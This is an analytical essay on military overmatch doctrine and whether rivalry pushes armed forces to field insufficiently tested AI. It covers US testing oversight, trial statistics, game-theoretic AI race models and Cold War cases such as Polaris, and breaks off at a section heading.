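# Military overmatch and the fielding of unverified AI

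## What overmatch means, and what it takes to verify a military AI system

In the US armed forces, overmatch means an advantage so large that an adversary cannot effectively use its own weapons or tactics. A military seeking overmatch measures its success against a particular rival. Testers instead compare a weapon with its specification and the job it has to do, to find out how often it fails and under what conditions.

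Armed forces now buy AI in the form of autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets after activation without further action by an operator, and decision-support systems, which recommend targets or actions to a human who decides. A military that fields one of these without enough evidence that it works as intended in the conditions of its use has fielded unverified AI. Early fielding alone does not show that the pursuit of an advantage leads militaries to do this, because a military may field a system early because of its doctrine, a rivalry that would exist under any doctrine, or pressure at home from budgets, politicians and suppliers.

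### Relative advantage and overmatch

Relative advantage is a broader term than overmatch. The U.S. Army's main manual on how to fight, *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022), defines it as "a location or condition, in any domain, relative to an adversary or enemy" that gives a force an opportunity to reach its objective or move towards it. The domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Even small advantages matter because they add up over time, and they matter most when the two sides are evenly matched. The Army revised the manual in March 2025, and in the passage reproduced by Maxwell (2025) in *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*, creating and exploiting relative advantages is still central to how Army forces operate.

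This definition sets no minimum level of performance. A radio network that works half the time gives an advantage over an enemy whose network works a third of the time, so long as a commander can exploit the difference. The advantage also doesn't have to come from equipment. *Relative Advantages*, The Lightning Press' commercial reprint of the doctrine, sorts advantages into human, information and physical ones, and lists fitness, training, leadership, morale and key terrain alongside better weapons.

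Overmatch is a more demanding idea and is more closely tied to procurement. *The U.S. Army Operating Concept* (2014), which the Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) wrote to guide the development of future forces, defines it as the use of capabilities or tactics to prevent or hinder "opposing forces from using their current or projected equipment or tactics". Because projected equipment may not exist yet, a force can only estimate whether it has overmatch, and a pessimistic forecast of a rival's progress is enough to make its current margin look thin.

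TRADOC traces the idea of overmatch to lessons-learned work at the US Joint Forces Command in 2005. Ten years later, Lieutenant General H.R. McMaster, who then ran TRADOC's work on future forces, told an audience, "We don't want any fair fights," explaining that a fair fight means barely winning (Leipold, 2015, *Innovation, technology keys to Army maintaining 'overmatch'*). He also expected opponents to evade, disrupt and copy American strengths, which makes overmatch a lead that a military has to keep renewing. The Army's chief of staff used the word in his foreword to the 2022 manual, and it appears again in the Pentagon's AI directives of 2026.

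The Army may not always have been able to measure overmatch. The National Research Council's *Making the Soldier Decisive on Future Battlefields* (2013) set out ways to give small infantry units "decisive overmatch", but its committee found that nobody was clearly responsible for developing the metrics. The Army did have mature metrics for armoured vehicles, so the difficulty was in measuring squads rather than in making comparisons at all.

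### From offset strategies to decision advantage

The United States sought overmatch before it used the word. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration relied on nuclear weapons to make up for the Soviet Union's larger armies. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had a comparable nuclear arsenal, so Harold Brown, the defence secretary, and William Perry, his head of research, invested in stealth aircraft, better sensors and precision-guided weapons to offset Soviet numbers. In 2014 Chuck Hagel, then defence secretary, began the search for a third "offset strategy", aimed at China and Russia, and his deputy Robert Work placed AI and autonomy at its centre.

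Since then, planners have shifted their focus from superior firepower towards faster thinking. "Decision advantage" means understanding a situation, deciding and acting sooner or better than the opponent, and the Pentagon used the phrase in the subtitle of its 2023 AI adoption strategy. The Army's counterpart is "information advantage", a condition in which a force holds the initiative in understanding, deciding and shaping how others behave. *ADP 3-13, Information*, the Army's first manual devoted to the subject, gives commanders a framework for seeking it, and The Lightning Press' *Gaining Information Advantage* presents it as a route to "decision dominance". Chinese doctrine has comparable aims.

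These newer terms matter for AI because speed is easy to observe. A staff officer can see at once that software produced a list of targets in ten seconds where analysts would have taken an hour. Finding out whether the list was right may take weeks, and in a war nobody may ever find out. Decision advantage includes deciding better as well as sooner, so a military that measured only speed, however convenient that was, would be misreading its own term.

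### Doctrine, strategy and acquisition policy

Strategy identifies a military's rivals and aims, doctrine sets out how its forces fight with what they have, and acquisition policy governs what it buys and how much evidence it needs before buying. In the late Cold War, the United States' strategy was to offset Soviet numbers with American technology. It acquired sensors and guided missiles for this purpose, and its AirLand Battle doctrine of 1982 described how commanders should strike the Soviet formations waiting behind the front.

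TRADOC also writes concepts, which describe how commanders might use capabilities that the Army does not yet have. Its definition of overmatch comes from a concept, while the definition of relative advantage comes from doctrine. Overmatch, the stronger term, is therefore more closely tied to modernisation.

In practice the categories overlap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the Army's operational concept influences which weapons it buys, how it organises itself and how it trains. General Gary Brito, as head of TRADOC, went further in the U.S. Army's *US Army Training and Doctrine Command updates Army capstone doctrine*, calling doctrine "foundational for integrating all modernization efforts". Army officials objected mildly in a reply that the Congressional Research Service added to its primer in December 2025. They pointed out that concepts are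 not strategies and assign no duties to other departments, but granted that concepts outline how forces might develop capabilities.

None of this settles how much testing is enough, and the 2014 concept could be cited in support of either more or less. TRADOC listed acquisition law and Pentagon regulations among the obstacles to fielding new equipment quickly. In the same document, it asked for systems that are as reliable as possible, degrade gracefully and allow for enemy countermeasures.

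### "Better than theirs" and "good enough"

Suppose two rivals each have software that picks out missile launchers in drone video. One side's software mistakes a civilian lorry for a launcher once in every 50 uses, and the other's does so once in every 20. The first side is comfortably ahead by the standard "better than theirs". But if an absolute standard requires the software to fail less than once in a thousand uses, the first side's error rate is 20 times the limit. In 5,000 uses, its software will make about 100 such mistakes, where the standard would allow fewer than five. The rival's software would make about 250, but that does not make the first side's any safer for civilians.

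A relative standard can also be stricter than an absolute one, depending on the rival. If the rival's software failed once in 5,000 uses, a system that met the absolute standard would still be behind, and its owner would have a reason to keep testing and improving it. A military can also adopt both standards, by demanding superiority over the enemy and setting a fixed limit on failures.

States that fear one another often care less about what they gain than about who gains more. Kenneth Waltz made this concern for relative gains central to his theory of international politics in 1979. Two rivals might both be safer if both tested their AI for another year, but either may refuse if it thinks the year would help the other catch up. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that relative gains matter when a state could use its gain to fight the other without unacceptable losses, and matter less when those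 losses would be too great for war to be a usable option. They seem likely to matter a good deal in military AI, since the gain is military from the start.

A security dilemma can arise even when no state wants superiority. In the dilemma John Herz described in 1950, a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours arm in turn because they cannot be sure of its purpose, and everyone ends up no safer than before. Robert Jervis added in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and outsiders cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. That distinction is very hard to make with software, because the same image recogniser can guide an interceptor or a strike, and a satellite photograph cannot show what the software does. Two states with no doctrine of overmatch could still rush AI into service out of mutual fear, so evidence that rivals field AI early is not by itself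 evidence against the doctrine.

### How testers verify a weapon

Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) checks whether a system meets its specification and serves its purpose. Developmental testing comes early, while engineers can still change the design cheaply. The engineers, often the manufacturer's own, check under controlled conditions whether the design meets the specification. In operational testing, ordinary military users operate the weapon under realistic conditions against a simulated enemy. A sensor with the range its contract requires can pass every developmental test and then fail in operational testing because dust clogs it or tired soldiers misread its display.

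In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing of major weapons. Congress created the office in 1983 in response to scandals that included M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (U.S. Senate, 2026). The armed services run the tests. DOT&E approves their plans, judges whether the testing was adequate, and reports to the defence secretary and Congress independently of the offices that buy the weapons. US law bars full-rate production of a major weapon until the director has reported, but the report need not be favourable.

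DOT&E judges whether a weapon is effective, meaning that a unit equipped with it can carry out its mission, and suitable, meaning that it is reliable, available and safe enough to use. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates 4 of 11 systems (36 per cent) as effective and 3 of 13 (23 per cent) as suitable, compared with 53 and 48 per cent over the previous nine years. The drop may mean little with so few systems. The gaps in the evidence matter more. The office lacked the data for a full assessment in 10 of its 28 system evaluations, and it listed a lack of operational testing before early fielding as one reason for inadequate testing.

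The office itself has shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. It had 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026, according to totals from the staffing table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). (Warren and Norcross, citing another page of the audit, give 126 as the starting figure.) DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173, partly because the office merged some entries. Coverage is thinnest for the "middle tier of acquisition", a route that speeds up fielding by bypassing some traditional steps (Military Times, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, and DOT&E staff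 told GAO (2026) that the services could use the route to avoid some operational tests. By the end of August the office had also taken its public reports off its website (Terrill, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026).

Hegseth's order promised savings of more than $300 million a year, which suggests that domestic concerns drove it more than foreign rivalry did. But in DOT&E's annual report, Carroll Quade, who was performing the duties of director, cited evolving threats as a reason to test faster. Testing faster doesn't have to mean testing less. According to the U.S. Senate letter, GAO's earlier audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), found that the policies behind most of the Pentagon's weapons spending largely left out good practices such as involving testers early, when faults are cheap to fix.

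### Why machine learning is harder to test

These procedures were developed for hardware and conventional software. A machine-learning system's behaviour comes from training a model on examples, rather than from programmers writing it out line by line. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components, and the methods for assessing them are still emerging.

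Military AI is hard to verify partly because nobody can write a complete specification for it. An engineer can state a missile's range in kilometres, but cannot describe how a hostile vehicle looks from every angle, in every light and under every kind of camouflage, so the training examples serve as the definition. Testers can only sample the model's behaviour, without a full list of requirements to check it against.

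Sampling works well when behaviour changes smoothly from one condition to the next. A gun that fires reliably at freezing point and at 40 degrees will very probably fire at 20. But a model trained on pictures of a desert in summer may do badly in snow, or in the same desert after the enemy has repainted its trucks, and its scores from the original desert do little to predict either failure. An enemy will also look for such weaknesses. Once it finds a decoy that fools the software, it will keep using that decoy, so a failure rate of one in a thousand against ordinary scenes can become near-certain failure in a particular battle.

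Updates also make a system harder to verify. Developers often retrain models, sometimes to fix faults that testers found, and a retrained model can behave differently in situations where the old one did well. Test results for the old version therefore apply only partly to the new one. Forbidding updates would keep the test results valid, but it would also leave the system vulnerable to new ways the enemy finds to deceive it.

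### How many trials are enough

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 per cent and 299 trials, this is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 0.05. If the true rate were 1 per cent or worse, testers would therefore see 299 trials without a failure less than one time in twenty. This is why about 300 trials without a failure support a rate below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If one trial fails, testers need 473 trials in total to support the same claim.

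Under the same formula, the number of trials needed depends heavily on the standard chosen. In the earlier example of the rivals with drone software, testers need 59 trials without a failure to show at 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less often than a rival's one in 20. To show that it fails less than once in a thousand uses, they need 2,995. The relative standard therefore takes about a fiftieth as many trials when the rival is weak, but a system that really fails once in 50 uses would get through the 59 trials by luck about 30 per cent of the time. Against a rival that failed once in 5,000 uses, the relative standard would take more trials than the once-in-a-thousand standard. These comparisons assume that the military knows the rival's failure rate, but it usually has only an intelligence estimate.

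The figures hold only for conditions like those of the test. Three hundred passes over the same village on the same afternoon are not 300 independent trials. Two levels of light, three kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and jamming either on or off make 36 combinations, and running 299 trials in each would take 10,764 trials. Testers avoid such totals through design of experiments, an approach DOT&E promotes, which plans trials so that results in one condition also help estimate performance in another. This reduces the number of trials needed only if performance varies predictably between conditions, which is doubtful for machine learning.

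Running enough tests is seldom the obstacle for software, since a computer can run an image recogniser on thousands of recorded scenes overnight. It is harder to know whether those recordings resemble the war in which the system will be used. Simulations raise the same problem. DOT&E accepts that live tests cannot cover every combat scenario and that models must fill the gap, but in fiscal 2025 it rejected one test plan and one master plan because the programmes lacked the resources to check their simulations against reality.

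How much evidence a military needs also depends on how much harm a failure would do. After thirty trials without a failure, a system's true failure rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. That may be enough evidence for software that forecasts demand for spare parts, but it is nowhere near enough for software that selects targets. Specialists call belief in a system's performance "justified confidence" when the evidence behind it is strong enough for the system's use and the consequences of failure.

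## Does competing for advantage lower the standard of proof? The argument and its critics

A military deciding how much evidence is enough has to weigh the harm a failure would do against the risk of waiting for more tests, and a rival can increase that risk. Some analysts expect militaries to respond by fielding weapons they do not yet understand. Others reply that a military facing a dangerous rival has more reason than anyone to want weapons that work.

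### Superiority and accidents

In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security think tank, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig accepts that the United States has good reasons to seek technological superiority over every potential adversary. He objects only to equating superiority with security. Superiority helps deter attacks, because an enemy that expects to lose may decide not to start one, but deterrence doesn't prevent malfunctions, which are unintentional.

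Danzig expects the pursuit of superiority to make accidents more likely. New military technologies almost always spread soon after their invention, often to countries that care less about safety and spend less on it. As more of these systems enter service, they interact in more ways, and he doubts anyone can reliably estimate the resulting risk. He has little confidence in the usual safeguard of having a person approve each use of force. "Error is as important as malevolence," he said in Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), adding that the people who make such errors are often quite clever.

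This argument is about the total amount of risk in the world, and it could be right even if no military ever skipped a test. The United States might verify each of its own systems thoroughly and still be in more danger because others had copied them badly. Concluding that the United States would field unverified AI requires the further claim that competition changes how much a military tests.

Danzig himself urged the Pentagon to adopt AI for cyber operations much faster in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025. Whoever first has a model that finds software flaws can repair its own systems before others attack them, an advantage he called "significant but perishable". He also worried that competition might lead to "all kinds of bad acts" by paranoid governments, then added that "paranoid" might be the wrong word because they could be right. His two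 positions are compatible, because a military that delays a cyber defence also takes a safety risk by leaving its networks open to attack in the meantime.

### Cutting corners without an arms race

The claim about testing comes more directly from Paul Scharre, who also works at CNAS. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) begins by denying that an AI arms race exists. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which reserves the term for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Spending normally grows 4 to 5 per cent a year, and in an arms race it grows more than 10 per cent. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Those figures are old, but Scharre's warning about safety doesn't depend on them.

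Scharre thinks states are caught in a security dilemma over AI that could hurt them in two ways. They might automate more and more of their fighting to keep up with each other's speed. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". States might also rush systems into service before testing them fully, which Scharre calls a "race to the bottom" on safety. Each side only has to believe that the other is about to field something for this to happen, so officials who announce an arms race may help cause its worst effect.

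Scharre points out that even a slow military bureaucracy can rush some stages of a programme. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from first concept to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Armed forces are also used to accidents. More than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020.

His most detailed example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. The programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. In April 2000 a V-22 entered this state and crashed, killing 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

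The V-22 shows that a military will cut tests under pressure and that people can die as a result, but the pressure came from the budget rather than a rival. The F-35 doesn't obviously support the argument either, since Scharre describes its early production as a failure of acquisition and cites no foreign programme that forced the pace. On the most important step, from rivalry to less testing, he says that militaries "may be more willing to accept risk" than they would otherwise be. This is plausible, but his cases don't establish it.

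Other research also points to domestic causes. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines accidents in which military software played a part, and traces them to choices by senior procurement officials and contractors that "set end-users up to fail". A 2026 essay, *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, blames competition between the armed services, programme managers who exaggerate to win funds, and a "can-do" culture that makes Americans too hopeful about new weapons in the short run. The same essay opens with the US quest for overmatch, which is hard to separate from these domestic causes because an official with a weak programme will find it easier to get money by pointing to China.

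Optimism about a new weapon doesn't always lead to early fielding. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic rail gun that its supporters called revolutionary. The Navy cancelled it in 2021 because the barrels wore out quickly and ships could not supply enough power.

### Why an unreliable weapon gives no advantage

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons, makes the opposing case. "Militaries want their systems to work," he writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). A weapon that breaks down or hits the wrong target gives its owner no advantage. On this view, reliability is part of the advantage a military is competing for, and it is more valuable against a stronger rival.

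In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz told Schneider that commanders and operators are "strongly incentivized to get it right" because their lives depend on reliable weapons. They also want to control when and where force is used, so they are wary of systems whose behaviour they cannot predict. According to Horowitz, the fear that nobody can fully validate AI in critical systems is already a major obstacle to the US military adopting it.

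Too much caution also leads to deaths. At the start of the American Civil War, breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature technology, but leading Union generals distrusted them and wanted their soldiers to keep the familiar muzzle-loaders. The delay probably hurt the Union Army's performance. Horowitz calls this a "trust gap", a period in which a technology works better than people think it does. The same thing could happen with AI. If an autonomous weapon hits its intended target more reliably than an exhausted 18-year-old does, a commander who holds it back for another year of tests uses the less accurate option in the meantime, and nobody will investigate the extra deaths as failures of a new system because the old one caused them.

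I think this is a good argument against the idea that militaries are indifferent to failure. It is a weaker argument that they will test enough, because a military can want a weapon to work without knowing whether it does. Horowitz's own account of how technologies mature begins with a period of hype, when users think a system is better than it is. A military could field unverified AI at that stage in good faith. Major wars are also rare, so it might not discover the mistake for years.

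The incentive is weaker still for people who do not bear the consequences. A weapon can be reliable enough for the unit that fires it and still endanger civilians nearby. Horowitz worries less about drone swarms than about senior leaders who trust AI recommendations too much, since the training and procedures that discipline soldiers in the field do not necessarily apply to them. Errors in such recommendations are also harder to spot. An operator can, in principle, check whether software has correctly identified a vehicle, but *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, notes that the challenge is different for a large language model that analyses intelligence or helps to plan an operation.

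Being weaker than an adversary may also lower the standard of proof. Horowitz expects risky automation to tempt nuclear-armed states more if they doubt they could retaliate after a first strike. In conventional war, too, a military can more safely switch off a doubtful system when its enemy is weak. In Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft. Restricting how the batteries operated ended these incidents, but according to an article in War on the Rocks, this might not have been possible if Iraq's forces had posed a greater threat.

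### What the race models assume

Game theorists have tried to work out when competitors give up safety. Much of this work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the "enmity" between them. A rival's success is therefore as good as the team's own when *e* is 0 and as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

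If a team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But with *n* teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. At this equilibrium, no team gains by changing only its own choice.

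With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity (*e*) of 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. That chance rises to 80 per cent with five teams, and falls to zero if the enmity between two teams is halved. More knowledge increases the risk. When two teams with an enmity of 1 know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the formulas give a 67 per cent chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues explain that a leader who can see a close rival cuts safety to stay in front.

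Enmity is the quantity in the model closest to a doctrine of relative advantage, because it measures how much a team minds another's success. It does not measure doctrine itself, though, since mutual fear alone can produce enmity.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapted the model to two states developing a dangerous military technology. In their version the state with the higher score is more likely to win, but not certain to. A parameter *m*, the "decisiveness" of the race, determines how much a lead helps. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of victory when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6 and 99 per cent when it is 50. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because a state has more reason to give up safety for a lead when that lead does more to improve its odds.

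Decisiveness also changes how information affects safety. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than secrecy until *m* reaches 6, and more dangerous after that. They cite the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the effects of secrecy. In 1957 the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when the United States learned of its mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case is good evidence that a false estimate can speed up a build-up, but missile counts don't show whether either country tested its missiles less.

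Both models subtract safety from performance, which Horowitz would dispute. Testing delays fielding, but a weapon that has passed good testing also performs better in war, and the formula leaves this out. If each unit of safety added more to a state's performance than it took away, both states would choose complete safety. In both models, a disaster also hurts everyone equally, as an escaped pathogen might. But when a target recogniser fails in battle, it usually harms its owner's forces, civilians or both, and the enemy may benefit.

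A military that could keep testing faces a choice closer to the one in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). In each period, two states decide whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better, and either may learn enough to overtake the other. According to the paper, a laggard that is far behind, or not very hostile to the leader, holds back from risky technology unless it catches up, while a capable and very hostile laggard cuts corners on safety. Stafford and colleagues compare the latter to a runner who is just far enough behind to win only by cheating. In that situation, the shared risk falls when the laggard draws level, contrary to the usual expectation that the closest races are the most dangerous.

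The model also complicates the case for better testing, because making a technology somewhat safer can encourage states to deploy a more powerful and riskier version than they would have dared to use before. Beyond a certain level of safety, this effect disappears and further improvements reduce the total risk.

Models from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern a race to superintelligent AI, and they disagree about whether self-interest leads to restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it does not. If a catastrophe would hurt both states whoever caused it, each state faces the same loss whether it or its rival moves first. That loss cancels out when a state compares the two outcomes, so only the fear of being second affects its choice.

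*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries might choose a moratorium out of self-interest. In its model, a country that races lowers its safety from 1 to 0.85 but becomes more likely to win. If there is no disaster, the losing country still gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. With the model's technological uncertainty set at 0.15, a country that races while an equally capable rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 73 per cent. If the lost safety is taken to mean a 15 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing, racing is better only when *W* is above about 0.55. For a technology that would give its winner a modest lead, pausing is therefore better as long as the other side pauses too.

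Rivals might also slow down without any agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two firms that choose their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. In one pattern of play, the leader gets a certain distance ahead of what is safe and then stops until safety research or its rival catches up, while the follower always races. The paper suggests its results might also apply to the United States and China. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make such pacing harder to sustain in a similar model by Fudenberg and Koh. Armstrong and colleagues had found that ignorance was safest, but the teams in their model choose only once and cannot respond to each other later.

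Some researchers have studied how people play such games. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses rules from Domingos and Han, in which an unsafe move takes a player forward 1.5 steps and a safe move takes them forward 1, over nine rounds on average. Each unsafe move raises the chance that the player will lose all of their own winnings. *To regulate or not* (2019) also places the risk on the player who takes it, which suits a weapon that mainly endangers its owner. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe moves more often, and participants also responded to what their opponents had just done. Defence ministries are very different from players of a short game, because they have testers, lawyers and years to decide. But the result counts against the view that nobody would take extra risks with a system whose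 failure would hurt them.

In a post about their work, *Information in Risky Technology Races*, some of these modellers caution readers against relying too heavily on any single model, "including our own!" That seems right. The models are most useful for showing what would have to be true for rivalry to reduce safety: that testing hurts a state's position in the race more than the resulting performance gains help it, that small leads matter a great deal, and that the state does not want its rival to succeed.

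### A worked example

A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how a rival can change the evidence a military needs. Suppose first that no rival system exists, and that a new system works with probability *p*. If the military fields it, its chance of winning a war is 60 per cent if the system works and 35 per cent if it fails. If the military waits and keeps its old equipment, the chance is 50 per cent. Fielding is better when 60*p* + 35(1 − *p*) > 50, or *p* > 0.60.

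If the rival has fielded a similar system, the military's chances all fall, to 50 per cent if its own system works, 30 per cent if it fails and 40 per cent if the military waits. The confidence needed to justify fielding drops to 50 per cent, so a military that is 55 per cent confident that its system works should now field it, whereas before it should have waited.

| Situation | System works | System fails | Wait | Field if *p* exceeds |
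|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival system | 60 | 35 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Rival has a system | 50 | 30 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Rival has a system; harm to third parties counts as 5 points | 50 | 25 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Rival has a system and can exploit a failure | 50 | 20 | 40 | 0.67 |

The threshold falls because the rival's system lowers the value of waiting by ten points but the value of a failed gamble by only five, which leaves the military with less to lose by gambling. If the system had lowered all three values by ten points, the threshold would have stayed at 0.60. So a rival's progress does not automatically justify a lower standard of proof, even for a military that cares only about winning.

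In the third row, the military also counts the harm a failure would do to third parties, such as civilians, as a loss of five points. This raises the threshold back to 0.60, the same as in the first row. But the rival still lowers the threshold, which would be 0.67 if the military counted the same harm and there were no rival system.

The last row again leaves out civilians and assumes that the enemy can exploit a failure, perhaps by feeding the software decoys. A failed system now leaves only a 20 per cent chance of victory, so the military needs more confidence in the system than it did without a rival. A proper measure of overmatch has to include this possibility, because an adversary that can exploit a weapon's faults can still use its own tactics effectively. A military that counts only how many systems are in service, or how fast they find targets, would miss it. Whether competition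 weakens or strengthens the need for evidence therefore depends on what the military includes when it compares itself with its rival.

The calculation so far assumes that the military learns nothing by waiting, but the point of waiting is usually to test. In the second row, a military that is 55 per cent confident in the system has a 41 per cent chance of winning if it fields the system now and a 40 per cent chance if it simply waits. If it first runs a test that shows for certain whether the system works, and fields the system only if it does, the chance is 45.5 per cent. Testing first is better unless war is more than about 80 per cent likely to break out before the test ends. Real tests are less conclusive, so they are less valuable. Even so, a lower threshold is a much better reason to replace old equipment than to skip a test, except for a country that is at war or expects to be very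 soon.

### Whether voters care about a rival's weapons

Politicians might also hurry a weapon into service because voters want to keep up with other countries. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) reports a survey experiment in which Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons depended on the context they heard. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' report of a later lecture, *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz found more support among people who heard that the weapons would protect US forces or that other countries were developing them. When people learned that adversaries already had the technology, he said, their moral qualms "go away".

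Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who had run an earlier survey, thought this overstated the result. In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), she wrote that the respondents were only "somewhat less averse" to the weapons, and that leading questions can push people towards almost any answer. Horowitz replied in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that questions without context have problems too, because someone who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones, and many people have no settled opinion.

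A general threat seems to have a modest effect. *Adopting AI* (2023), which draws on US surveys from 2018 and 2020, reports average support for autonomous weapons of 2.03, rising about 14 per cent to 2.31 when the question describes a situation of high importance for national security. The question did not single out a rival's adoption of the weapons. *AI on the Battlefield?* has since examined external threats with 2,500 US respondents, on the grounds that people now know more about AI and the world has become less certain.

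Public support for autonomous weapons may depend more on information about their reliability than on who the enemy is. In Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues describe an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, another survey experiment, examined worries about accidents, responsibility and human dignity.

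These surveys measure approval of weapons, not approval of less testing. A voter who hears that China has autonomous weapons might want the United States to have them too and still expect the Pentagon to test them.

### Four questions for the cases

Models and surveys cannot establish what militaries actually do, so the next test is the record of weapons they fielded under competitive pressure. The cases can be compared on four questions.

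1. **How did the military define success?** It may have wanted to win a particular kind of battle, to have more weapons than its rival or to meet a date. A target such as a number of launchers can be met with launchers that do not work.

2. **What did it know about reliability when it fielded the weapon?** A military that understood the risk and accepted it made a different decision from one that overestimated its weapon. Better testing would have informed the overconfident military, but might not have changed the other's mind.

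3. **Did the rival cause anyone to cut testing?** It is not enough that a rival existed at the time, since the V-22 programme skipped tests to meet a funding deadline. Stronger evidence would be a record of officials shortening or postponing a test because of what they believed the rival was about to do.

4. **What happened afterwards?** The weapon may have failed, improved in service or deterred an attack. If nobody ever used it in war, the absence of a disaster is weak evidence that fielding it early was safe.

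## Two Cold War systems fielded before they were proven: Polaris warheads and Soviet warning satellites

Polaris missiles gave the US Navy a nuclear force that could survive a surprise attack, and Oko satellites gave the Soviet Union earlier warning of one. Both systems entered service with serious faults. The Navy's first ballistic missile submarine went on patrol in November 1960 with a type of warhead that later jammed in storage, and in September 1983 the Soviet satellites gave a false alarm of an American attack. Rivalry plainly explains why the two countries wanted these systems, but it is harder to show that it also made them field the systems too early.

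### The missile gap and the Polaris schedule

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket it had designed as an intercontinental missile. The United States had no such missiles in service, and many American officials and politicians concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have many. They called this supposed shortfall the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By 1961 the United States was in fact ahead by ten to one. The highest estimates of Soviet strength had come from the US Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles, so domestic interests may have inflated the threat that the country was racing to meet.

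The Navy had started work on Polaris before Sputnik. Its planners wanted missiles on submarines because an enemy could not easily find and destroy them in a first strike. In the summer of 1956 the physicist Edward Teller told a Navy study that his laboratory at Livermore, California, could build a warhead light enough for a missile that would fit in a submarine. Nobody had yet built such a warhead. Livermore was competing for work with the older weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and the Navy was competing with the Air Force for a share of the nuclear mission, so both had reasons to promise a great deal.

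After Sputnik, the Pentagon brought the first Polaris deployment forward from 1963 to 1960, clearly out of fear of the Soviet Union. To meet the new date, shipbuilders cut open an attack submarine already under construction and inserted a section for 16 missiles. The Navy also accepted a range of 1,200 nautical miles for the first version instead of the 1,500 it wanted. It knew about the shorter range and planned to correct it in the next version, but it did not know that the warhead had a fault.

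### A warhead that Livermore could not finish testing

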